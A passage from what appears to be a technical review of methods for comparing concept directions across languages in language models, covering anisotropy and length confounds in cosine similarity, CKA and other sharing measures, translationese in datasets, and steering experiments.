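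| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, 80 to 86% of the shared mass was also present when the sentences were shuffled into unrelated pairs. Without this control, a researcher could have mistaken all of the shared mass for shared meaning. The remainder is small but real, and it was largest in the first third of each model.

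Shuffling removes whatever all sentences have in common, such as full stops, but not surface material specific to one translation pair, such as a year in digits or a name in Latin letters. GPT-2 offers a rough check on the effect of this material, because it learned almost entirely from English but would still receive the digits and Latin names that both sentences share. Its excess was close to zero, which suggests that such material contributes little here, though GPT-2 could also be too weak to group the surrounding tokens in a comparable way.

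Specht and colleagues had another language model label the shared concepts. Semantic concepts group tokens by meaning or topic, while syntactic concepts group them by grammar or form, including punctuation and position in the sentence. The excess from semantic concepts was highest in early layers and declined towards the middle. In two of the Qwen models, syntactic concepts also had a small peak within the first four layers, which the researchers suggest could come from shared punctuation or sentence structure. Much of the excess had no label, so we can't conclude that most of what the languages share is meaning.

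### Choosing a pair

Two comparisons that differ only in script are more informative than any single comparison, and Serbian makes this possible because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A researcher could compute a sentiment direction from Serbian reviews in Cyrillic and another from the same reviews in Latin letters, then compare each with a Russian direction. If the cosine with Russian were 0.7 for the Cyrillic version and 0.5 for the Latin one, the difference of 0.2 would measure how much the shared alphabet adds, provided that the model processes both versions equally well.

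| Pair | What it controls | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Italian | Grammar and script are similar, so neither is likely to explain a poor match | Cognates, names and word pieces can produce agreement by themselves |
| Hindi–Urdu | Almost no shared tokens, with very similar everyday grammar and vocabulary | Words that sound alike may still match, and formal vocabulary differs |
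| Serbian (Latin)–Serbian (Cyrillic) | Only the letters change, while words, word order and meaning stay the same | Agreement shows independence from spelling, not from language |
| English–Mandarin | No shared letters or common ancestry, and few cognates | Digits and Latin names remain, and a poor match has many possible causes |
| Chinese–Japanese | Very different grammar and no common ancestry | Shared characters and borrowed words can act like cognates |

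## Can the similarity measure create agreement by itself?

Common similarity measures, including cosine, can give high values even for unrelated texts. These values depend on the model, the language and the length of the texts. The cosine between English and Mandarin activations can therefore be misleading, even though the two languages share few words or letters that could distort the comparison.

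### Why unrelated texts can have a cosine above 0.9

Anisotropy means that activations lie in a narrow cone to one side of the origin, the point where every number in an activation is zero. A simple model of it writes each activation as a vector $\mathbf{m}$ that all activations have in common, plus a part that varies:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{e}_i.$$

If the varying parts of two unrelated texts are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf{m}$, then

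$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_1,\mathbf{h}_2) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2}.$$

When $\mathbf{m}$ is three times as long as $\mathbf{e}$, the cosine is 0.9, even if the texts share no topic, word or language.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured this baseline in ten models. They averaged each question's activations over its tokens and compared random pairs of English questions with different answers. The average cosine ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it was above 0.90 in all five Qwen models.

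They wanted to know whether a question that mixes two languages lies closer to its English version or to its version in the other language. To make models comparable, they rescaled each cosine $s$ using the baseline $b$ for unrelated questions:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

After rescaling, unrelated questions score 0 on average and identical ones score 1. With each model's average baseline, a raw cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.51 in Aya-Expanse-8B but −0.17 in Qwen3.5-27B. The negative score means that two questions with a raw cosine of 0.9 in Qwen3.5-27B are less similar than unrelated questions are on average.

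Rescaling also magnifies small differences when the baseline is close to 1. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a difference of 0.01 between two raw cosines becomes almost 0.5. Park and colleagues therefore went back to raw values when they plotted their results layer by layer.

A baseline from English questions may not suit other languages. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) compared random pairs of tokens within each of 30 languages, in nine models. In most layers, the cosines were higher for languages with less text on the web. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the cosine was −0.93. The pattern was less regular in the Gemma 3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the correlation was +0.80 a quarter of the way through and −0.75 halfway through. A baseline for English and Yoruba should therefore come from unrelated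 texts, one in each language, at the same layer as the real comparison.

### Longer texts look more alike

Averaging over tokens makes the baseline depend on length as well. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the effect from the same simple model. Suppose that each token's activation is $\mathbf{m}$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The noise for one token has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2 d$. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mathbf{m}$ unchanged, but the noise partly cancels and its squared length falls to $\sigma^2 d/n$. For two unrelated texts with $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

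$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\sigma^2 d}{n_A\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\sigma^2 d}{n_B\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2}}},$$

which rises with both $n_A$ and $n_B$.

Mitra and Kumar checked the effect on random vectors, with $\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 4096$. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.02 for two single tokens, 0.42 for two texts of 30 tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens. For one text of 100 tokens and one of 30, it gives 0.55. A translation that needs more tokens than the original can therefore change the cosine without any change in meaning.

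Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide to actual models. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two sentences' token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine across 442 English–French pairs and 33% across 428 English–German pairs. Some of that may reflect differences in meaning, because a translation of very different length may also be looser.

Mitra and Kumar also argue that the effect makes English look like a hub for other languages, because English text needs fewer tokens. But under their formula, fewer tokens mean a lower expected cosine, so the effect should make English look less central.

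As an alternative, they recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA). It takes matched items, such as sentences and their translations, and puts the activations for one language in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those for the other in the rows of $Y$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Researchers normally subtract each column's mean first, which is the "centered" in the name. CKA is 1 when the items have the same arrangement in both languages, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. It can therefore detect a common structure that a cosine between individual vectors would miss.

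In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA. To get matching rows from sentences with different numbers of tokens, Mitra and Kumar used only the positions where both sentences contain the same token, and kept only sentence pairs with at least three such tokens. In English and French, many of these tokens will be names, numbers, punctuation marks and cognates, so their measure brings back the token confound even though it removes the length effect.

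The average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which left almost no variation for length to explain. The paper takes this value as evidence that the languages converge. However, its printed formula doesn't subtract the column means, and if CKA was computed that way, a large $\mathbf{m}$ alone could bring the result close to 1.

### Four measures that disagree

If different measures give different answers for the same models, something outside the comparison has to decide between them. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, used cross-lingual transfer for this. They trained 21 models from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families on five tasks in English and tested them in up to nine other languages. Then they checked whether the models that transferred better also scored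 higher on four measures of sharing, computed from the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages:

| Measure | What it captures | Rank correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | Whether a token's five nearest neighbours come from several other languages | 0.90 |
| Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) | Whether each neuron is high and low for the same sentences in two languages | 0.84 |
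| GMM dominance | How often a token looks more typical of another language than of its own | 0.52 |
| CKA | Whether sentences have the same arrangement in two languages | 0.14 |

CKA was similar for OPT-6.7B (0.58), which was trained mostly on English, and Qwen3-8B (0.63), although their transfer scores differed much more (0.41 and 0.67).

GMM dominance failed in two ways. The method first keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance in the activations. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, this left two dimensions out of as many as 5,120 at the layer with the highest score. A probe restricted to those two dimensions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded dimensions was right 96 to 99% of the time. The models seemed to mix their languages because the method had discarded the information that separates them. In XGLM,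 the variance was spread over many more dimensions and the score stayed near zero, even though XGLM-4.5B had a transfer score of 0.55, close to the 0.60 of the largest BLOOM model.

Subtracting the mean activation, a common remedy for anisotropy, changed a model's highest ILO value by only 0.003 on average. When Holmström and colleagues computed ILO on whole-sentence averages instead of single tokens, the change averaged 0.043 and reached 0.127, and it was largest in the most anisotropic models. They attribute CKA's poor performance to the shared direction of the cone, but their version of CKA already subtracts the mean, so a constant $\mathbf{m}$ can't be the cause. CKA more likely did poorly because it gives most weight to the few directions in which activations vary most. ANC, which weights every neuron equally, did much better.

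ILO was the only measure that also predicted transfer among models of the same family, but surface features can still affect it. For example, a comma in French text may have commas from five other languages as its nearest neighbours. All four measures correlated with vocabulary overlap (about 0.33 to 0.41), although ILO's link with transfer across languages remained when the researchers controlled for shared subwords.

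### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Anisotropy affects comparisons of whole activations much more than comparisons of concept directions. The vector $\mathbf{m}$ cancels in a difference-in-means, just as the part common to all texts in a language does. The 0.9 baselines that Park and colleagues found therefore don't apply to concept directions. The length effect doesn't apply either, because averaging leaves $\mathbf{m}$ the same whether a text has 30 tokens or 100.

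This works only if $\mathbf{m}$ is the same at every token. Suppose instead that the first token of every text has an extra, very large vector $\mathbf{b}$, whatever the text is about. The average over $n$ tokens then contains $\mathbf{b}/n$, and the direction contains

$$\left(\overline{1/n^{+}}-\overline{1/n^{-}}\right)\mathbf{b},$$

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative texts. If positive texts have four tokens and negative ones five, the leftover is $0.05\,\mathbf{b}$. With a $\mathbf{b}$ 100 times as long as the concept part, the leftover is five times as long as the concept part. Two languages with this imbalance and nothing else in common would have a cosine of 0.96.

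Subtraction also does nothing about variance that is concentrated in a few dimensions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines near zero only if activations vary about equally in every dimension. If the variance along perpendicular axes is $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the expected squared cosine between two random differences is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}.$$

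If activations vary equally across 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.016, positive or negative. If all the variation is split equally between two dimensions, it is typically about 0.7. Holmström and colleagues found something close to the two-dimensional case at some layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3, though they pooled tokens from all positions, and activations at the end of a sentence may be spread more evenly. In a layer like that, two sentiment directions could easily have a cosine of 0.7 by chance.

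### Sentiment directions with cosines near 1

A very high cosine can be hard to interpret, as the lexicon study by Laurent and colleagues shows. They compared the sentiment direction from their pooled 11-language word list with directions from single languages, averaging the cosines over all layers. In Gemma-3-4B, the cosines ranged from 0.982 to 0.997. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian and 0.970 for Javanese. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the models have a "universal" sentiment axis. Their cosines are far higher than the 0.48 to 0.82 that Nguyen and colleagues found for negation.

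The pooled list includes the languages it is compared with, which guarantees some agreement. If the 11 directions were perpendicular and equally long, their average would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30, with each of them. But pooling explains little of the result, because the English and Javanese directions are almost as close to each other as to the pooled direction. The cosine between English and Javanese is 0.968 in Llama-3.2, 0.983 in Gemma-3 and 0.912 in Qwen-3.

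The lengths of the directions are more suspicious. In Llama-3.2, the sentiment direction reaches its full length at layer 1 and hardly changes until the last layers. Qwen-3 shows the same pattern from layer 6. Laurent and colleagues conclude that the models represent sentiment as a fixed property from early on. Another possible explanation is that a few very large dimensions unrelated to sentiment make up most of each direction's length, but nobody has tested this.

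The first-token example shows how this could happen. The sentiment directions come from averages over tokens, and most lexicon entries probably have only a few tokens. If positive entries tend to have fewer tokens than negative ones in every language, the same large first-token vector would enter every direction with the same sign. This could also explain why the Javanese direction is the shortest in all three models. The first token's weight in an average over $n$ tokens is $1/n$, which falls by 0.5 from one token to two but by only 0.05 from four to five, so less of that vector would remain in the direction for a language whose words split into many tokens.

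Another result fits the hypothesis. Laurent and colleagues steered with only the neurons that helped a classifier tell positive entries from negative ones. In Llama-3.2, the full direction has a length of up to about 25, but the part in those neurons has a length below 2.5. If the selected neurons account for a tenth of the length of both directions, they can contribute at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ to the cosine, so nearly all of the agreement would come from neurons that were not used for steering.

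This isn't proof, because the classifier picks a small set of neurons and may leave out many others that respond to sentiment. The hypothesis also fits Gemma-3 less well, since that model's direction grows towards the middle layers and then shrinks. Recomputing the cosines without the largest dimensions, or with only the selected neurons, would test the hypothesis directly.

The steering results are better evidence for a shared sentiment concept than the cosines. Steered with the direction from the English lexicon alone, Gemma-3 wrote text with the intended sentiment and in the right language in 90.7% of cases for German, 86.8% for Chinese and 54.6% for Hausa.

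For Hausa, the pooled direction did better still, at 58.9%. To test whether its length alone explained this, Laurent and colleagues rescaled the English direction to match it and generated 2,000 texts with each. The pooled direction produced the intended sentiment in 64.4% of texts, compared with 61.3% for the rescaled English one and 61.4% when they applied the English direction to the layers and neurons chosen for the pooled one. Both differences were statistically significant, but the advantage was not significant on the stricter measure, which also requires the text to be in Hausa. The pooled direction therefore seems to contain some useful information that the English one lacks, even though their cosine similarity is nearly 1.

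The choice of neurons mattered much more. In a smaller test of 100 Hausa texts, steering with the selected neurons produced the intended sentiment 66% of the time, compared with 17% for the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

When all the cosines are close to 1, they are little help in predicting how well steering will work. The English and Javanese directions have a cosine of 0.968 in Llama-3.2 and 0.983 in Gemma-3, but steering Javanese text with the English direction succeeded in 4.7% of cases in Llama-3.2 and 37.8% in Gemma-3. Cosines can be more informative in other settings. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models that generate both text and images, the closer a concept's text direction was to its image direction, the better each worked for steering the other kind of output.

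### What to compare a cosine with

A cosine between concept directions needs its own reference values, because neither zero nor the baseline for whole activations is reliable.

The cosine between directions for unrelated concepts, such as sentiment in English and grammatical number in French, is a useful baseline. If it is 0.6, a cosine of 0.7 between the English and French sentiment directions is weak evidence that the languages share a representation of sentiment in particular. The datasets for the two concepts should be as similar as possible in format and length. If positive reviews are longer than negative ones but singular and plural sentences are equally long, any length component left in the sentiment directions would raise their cosine without raising the baseline.

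*Shuffled labels* remove the concept while keeping the texts the same. The researcher assigns the labels at random, recomputes both directions, and repeats this many times. If the labels are shuffled independently in each language, the cosines should average about zero, and their spread shows how large a cosine can arise by chance. That spread would be very wide in a model whose activations vary mostly in two dimensions.

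With translated data, it also helps to give each text and its translation the same random label. Both directions then contain the same accidental differences in content, such as more sentences about food in one class, and their cosine $c$ may be well above zero. Adding more texts makes these shuffled directions shorter but doesn't necessarily lower $c$, so their length matters too. If they are $s$ times as long as the real directions in both languages, and the concept parts have a true cosine of $r$, the observed cosine is roughly

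$$(1-s^2)\,r + s^2 c.$$

With $c = 0.7$, the accidental differences add 0.06 when $s = 0.3$ and 0.45 when $s = 0.8$, which is more likely in a small dataset.

The highest cosine one can expect depends on how reliable the two directions are, which researchers can estimate from the split-half cosine $\rho$ in each language. Suppose that the full dataset gives the true direction, with length 1, plus random noise with squared length $x$. Half the texts give twice the squared noise, so

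$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+2x}.$$

The reliability of the full estimate is $R = 1/(1+x)$, which equals $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, the quantity $g(\rho)$ in the correction that Said and colleagues used. If the noise in the two languages is independent, the observed cosine is the true one multiplied by a factor below 1:

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Dividing by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$ corrects for it.

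For example, suppose the split-half cosine is 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Yoruba. The reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.75, so an identical concept would give a cosine of only about 0.82. Correcting an observed cosine of 0.65 for attenuation gives $0.65/0.82$, or about 0.80.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. With split-half cosines of 0.1 in both languages, it multiplies the observed value, including any error, by 5.5. The correction also doesn't remove surface confounds, which can be as reproducible as the concept itself.

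Translated texts violate the assumption of independent noise because the same accidental imbalances occur in both languages. One solution is to compute the English direction from one half of the texts and the Yoruba direction from translations of the other half, so that no sentence contributes to both directions. Because each direction comes from half the data, the ceiling falls to $\sqrt{\rho_A \rho_B}$, which is 0.69 in the example.

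## What does translation leave in a text, and do models represent it?

Translations of the same texts share their content, including any accidental imbalances, and may also share traces of the translation process. Linguists call these traces translationese, meaning systematic differences between translated text and text originally written in the same language. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017), in *Found in Translation*, describe it as a statistical phenomenon, in which words and constructions occur at different rates in translations than in originals. Translationese is not the same as bad translation, and it appears even in the work of professionals translating into their native language.

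### What translation changes

The most obvious component is interference, the carry-over of wording or structure from the source language. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give many examples, including these:

| English | Literal Swedish | More idiomatic Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| A silly thing happened | En fånig sak hände | Något fånigt hände ("something silly happened") |
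| I am a translator | Jag är en översättare | Jag är översättare ("I am translator") |
| It's got good bones (of a house) | Den har bra ben | Den har bra stomme ("it has good framing") |

Word order carries over too. *Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data* (Jalota, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2023) pairs the translated sentence "That is not at all the case" with one originally written in English, "That is not the case at all". The translation follows the word order of the German "Das ist überhaupt nicht der Fall", which may be its source.

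Other traces of translation don't depend on the source language. Translators tend to simplify, choose conventional phrasing, and state what the original left implicit. For example, "He is rich. He is unhappy" might become "He is rich, but he is unhappy". Vocabulary also becomes less varied. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reports about 836,000 distinct words in 100 megabytes of native English web text, but only 351,000 to 611,000 in equally large samples that a language model had translated into English. Some of that gap could come from different topics, since the samples are not translations of the same pages.

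Machine translation usually stays closer to the source than human translation, because human translators more often reorder words or split sentences. In the Swedish dataset of 600 subtitle sentences, the share of distinct words was 33.0% for the specialised translation system OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for the human versions. The dataset exaggerates the usual contrast because the annotator picked sentences where OPUS-MT sounded translated and then wrote idiomatic alternatives.

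### How detectable the traces are

Translations are easy to detect in long texts. Rabinovich and colleagues trained classifiers on passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament. Using only sequences of three word classes (such as article, adjective, noun), the classifiers separated originals from translations with 97.6% accuracy in English and 98.4% in French. Topic is unlikely to explain the accuracy, since word classes contain almost no information about content.

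The traces of human and machine translation also overlap. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers only on human originals and human translations, using features such as function words, word classes and punctuation. The English classifier still identified machine-translated text as translated with 90% accuracy. They conclude that it detects translation itself, not just quirks of the dataset or of individual translators.

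That conclusion is plausible, but the test texts came from the same parliamentary collection as the training texts. When Valentini and colleagues switched to a more carefully filtered version of the collection, the English classifier's accuracy on human text fell from 99.4% to 94.2%, with the same number of training texts. The first English classifier had also labelled as translated some text that language models wrote directly in English. The new one rarely did, and Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier result may have been due to noise in the dataset.

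Translations are harder to detect in short texts. *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) compared German originals with translations from Spanish, in paragraphs averaging 80 tokens. A classifier with hand-chosen features reached 73.2% accuracy, while BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 92.2%. But BERT relied partly on the names of places and countries, so some of its advantage came from topic. *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019) removes topic differences by comparing original sentences with versions translated into another language and back, and reports much lower accuracy than earlier work.

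Telling human from machine translation is a different task, and a single sentence is often too little text for it. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, report that trained classifiers were 51 to 75% accurate on sentences and 62 to 97% on passages of up to 300 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers missed more translations from systems absent from the training data. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, cites evidence that even translation experts struggle to tell translated documents from originals, so a researcher can't rule out translationese by asking a native speaker whether the texts sound natural.

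Most contrastive datasets consist of single sentences, where the trace of translation is weak. But a difference-in-means averages over many sentences, so it can contain a trace too faint to detect in any one of them. The trace cancels if it is equally strong in both classes, but there is some reason to expect that it won't always be. In English and German parliamentary texts, Kunilovskaya found that the complexity of the source sentence was one of the best predictors of how much the result looked like a translation, though difficulty explained only part of the variation. If the positive texts in a dataset have more complicated syntax than the negative ones, their translations may contain more translationese.

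Generating texts directly in each language may not avoid the problem. When Valentini and colleagues had two language models write parliamentary speeches in German, the classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. This may be because the models learned from translated text or because they rely on English internally.

### Different source languages leave different traces

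Rabinovich and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the source language of English translations. It chose correctly among 14 languages 75.6% of the time, compared with 7.1% for guessing. Most errors were between related languages, such as two Romance ones, so translations from related languages resemble one another. Accuracy was 48.9% for translations into French, even though most of those texts had first been translated into English, so traces of the original language survived a second translation.

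Kunz tested how such traces affect a model trained on them. She trained small English models, each with 125 million parameters, on web text that Gemma-3-27B had translated into English from one of 24 languages. She then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often they assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English scored 75.4%, compared with 74.4% for translations from Swedish and 70.9% for translations from Arabic. Scores were generally higher when the source language had syntax similar to that of English. With a tenth of the data, native English had no clear advantage (67.1%, against 63.3 to 67.7% for the translations), so these differences seem to matter only when there is a fair amount of training text.

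Models trained on translations from similar languages were also better at predicting each other's training text. Kunz concludes that translated English has "dialects" that depend on the source language. The grammar scores are better evidence for this than the predictions, because web pages in different languages also cover different subjects, which could affect the predictions. A model trained on translated Persian pages might predict translated Urdu pages well partly because both sets of pages mention the same places.

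Translationese also affects the models being studied. Much of the web text in smaller languages is machine-translated, so what a model has learned as ordinary Javanese or Maltese may already contain a good deal of it.

### Removing the trace from embeddings

*Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether activations, as well as text, contain the trace. It took European Parliament sentences in English, German and Spanish, half originals and half translations, and represented each sentence as a single vector (an embedding) in four ways.

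A linear classifier could tell the two kinds of sentence apart in every case. It was 79 to 86% accurate using averaged activations from multilingual BERT. It still reached 64 to 72% with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the context, so much of the signal comes from which words the sentences contain.

They then removed the signal by iterative null-space projection, which works as follows:

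1. Train a linear classifier to separate originals from translations. Its weights form a vector $\mathbf{w}_1$.
2. Remove from every embedding its component along $\mathbf{w}_1$:

$$P_1\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}_1^\top\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}_1.$$

3. Train a new classifier on the results. If it still beats guessing, remove the component along its weights $\mathbf{w}_2$ too.
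4. Repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

The null space of a classifier is the set of vectors whose product with its weights is zero, and step 2 moves every embedding into it. For example, if $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{w}_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, their product is 2, so the new embedding is $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Its product with $\mathbf{w}_1$ is zero, and the first classifier can no longer learn anything from it. After $k$ rounds the embedding is

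$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1\,\mathbf{h}.$$

Accuracy fell to 50% for all languages and all four kinds of embedding, as expected, since the procedure continues until accuracy reaches that level. It is more informative to check what else the procedure removes, because any part of a concept that lies along the deleted directions is lost too.

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested the projection on an inference task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 65.6% with the original English sentences. It fell to 58.4% when they translated all the sentences into German and back, and rose to 60.1% after the projection. The projection therefore didn't destroy much of the meaning that the task requires. But it recovered less than a quarter of the loss, so most of the damage from translation was probably not in the deleted directions. Dutta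 Chowdhury and colleagues also warn that a linear classifier can't detect all of translationese.

The deleted directions may also have contained some topic information. The sentences come from the same parliamentary corpus in which Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues found that BERT relied on place names, so a direction that separates German originals from speeches translated from Spanish could partly separate talk about Germany from talk about Spain.

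### A vector from human and back-translated text

The best way to rule out differences in topic would be to compare a human original with a human translation of the same text in the same language, but Jalota and colleagues point out that such pairs don't exist. The usual substitute is back-translation, in which a system translates a text into another language and back. This keeps most of the content and adds traces of translation.

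Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used this to compute what they call a quality vector in each of 11 languages:

$$\mathbf{v}_L = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_L^{\,\text{human}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_L^{\,\text{back-translated}}.$$

This is a difference-in-means with human authorship as the concept. The study averaged activations over all tokens in two Gemma-2 and two Llama-3.1 models and scaled each vector to length 1. A linear probe distinguished human text from back-translated text well above chance from the first layer onwards, peaking at about 75 to 77% in the three models with reported figures. Because both versions have nearly the same content, this result gives better evidence than the 2022 study did that activations reflect how a text was produced.

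It is weaker evidence about native versus translated text, because some of the "human" text was itself translated. One of the two datasets, FLORES, consists of professional translations in all 11 languages, so for those sentences the vector contrasts human translation with the output of a small translation system, including its mistakes.

Cegin and colleagues then added the vector while the models wrote training examples for sentiment and topic classifiers. When they used simple prompts, steered at an early layer and tuned the steering strength separately for each case, the classifiers improved in 98% of the combinations of model and language, by an average of 2.3 to 4.6 points depending on the model. When they used one strength per layer and model, the classifiers improved in 80% of the combinations.

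These gains don't show that the texts became less like translations, because the researchers measured how useful and varied the texts were, but not how much translationese they contained. They also steered with language vectors, each the mean activation for one language minus the mean for the other ten. In the Llama models, the quality vector and the language vector pointed in almost opposite directions for eight of the 11 languages, yet both often helped. For Slovak in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 7 improved the classifiers by 4.3 points with the quality vector and by 4.0 with the language vector. If the gain came from moving towards human writing, the nearly opposite vector should have hurt. A simpler explanation is that either vector disturbs the model enough to make its output more varied.

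The cosines are suspicious because they are nearly perfect, close to +1 for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese and close to −1 for the other languages. Cegin and colleagues note that the first three are all Semitic. But Llama's tokenizer probably also splits words in those three languages into many pieces. The cosines may therefore reflect the very large first-token vector discussed earlier, which has less weight in an average when a text has more tokens.

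If back-translations are slightly shorter than the human texts, every quality vector would contain a negative multiple of the first-token vector. The language vectors would contain a negative multiple for languages that need many tokens and a positive one for the rest. If the first-token vector were large enough to dominate, the cosines between quality and language vectors would be +1 for languages that need many tokens and −1 for the others. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check by leaving out the first token.

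### Models often favour the translated phrasing

Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann looked at predictions instead of activations. For each of their 600 sentences, they compared the average log-probability per token that a model assigned to the OPUS-MT translation and to the human alternative. They tested 16 versions of Llama, EuroLLM and Gemma models, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

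When the models received only the Swedish sentences, they gave the human version the higher probability in 46 to 58% of pairs, and for nine of the 16 models the share was below 50%. This is close to an even split, even though the annotator had chosen sentences where the machine translation sounded unnatural. When the prompt also contained the English sentence and asked for a translation, the share fell to 32 to 49%. Adding up to ten preceding lines of dialogue usually raised it, though only two models ever passed 50%.

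The English sentence had an especially large effect on translations that the annotators labelled as too direct. In the three models examined more closely, the machine version scored higher in 37 to 45% of these cases without the English sentence, and in 54 to 71% with the English sentence and ten lines of dialogue. So the models seem to favour wording that follows the source. The result without the English sentence is harder to interpret, because machine translation also tends to use common words, which a language model will give a high probability wherever they come from. Neither result shows whether the models have a direction for translationese.

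### Do translations into different languages look alike?

If researchers translate a dataset from English into Swedish, German and Indonesian, each version will keep some English phrasing and sentence structure. The translations should therefore resemble one another, and the English original, more than texts originally written in those three languages do. Evidence from text shows that the source language leaves a recognisable trace in translations, but most of it comes from comparing translations from many languages into one, which doesn't test whether translations from one language into many resemble one another.

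There is much less evidence about activations. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that strict translations usually had activations closer to the English original than English paraphrases did. However, it covers only short texts containing personal details, such as email addresses, that a strict translation leaves unchanged.

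Closeness to English could also come from the model. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), models process text in other languages through representations close to English, which would apply to native and translated Swedish alike. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers would have to compare native and translated Swedish texts on the same topics and check which are closer to English.

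The trace of translation can make sentiment directions from two languages agree only if it has the same direction in both languages. Cegin and colleagues conclude that their quality vectors are largely independent of language, but they base this on comparing each one with the language vector. A more relevant test would compare the quality vectors with each other, for example German with Indonesian, using different texts for each and matching the human and back-translated versions for length. A high cosine would then suggest a common trace of machine translation, while a cosine near zero would mean that translationese could add little to the agreement between German and Indonesian concept directions, even if it were much stronger in one class than in the other.

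## Do directions from translated data match those from native-authored data?

How much translation could affect a published result depends on where the texts came from, which varies widely across studies of concept directions. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering towards logical validity works in nine languages besides English. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) looked for a common representation of emotions in eight datasets. The table lists the texts used in these two studies and in two from earlier sections. Brinkmann and colleagues appear twice because they used different texts for probing and for steering.

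| Study | Concept | Texts | Native or translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maraia and colleagues | Logical validity | Arguments built from English templates | Machine-translated by GPT-4 |
| *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* | Metaphor, idiom, irony, sarcasm | Annotated figurative texts and literal image captions | Unclear, probably mixed |
| Reichman and colleagues | Emotions | Tweets, comments, headlines, stories, plays and children's texts | Human-written in six languages |
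| Brinkmann and colleagues, probes | Grammar | Universal Dependencies sentences | Mostly gathered separately in each language |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, steering | Number, gender, tense | Sentence pairs based on English templates | Adapted and translated |

The 2025 study that reported nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages used prompts machine-translated from English.

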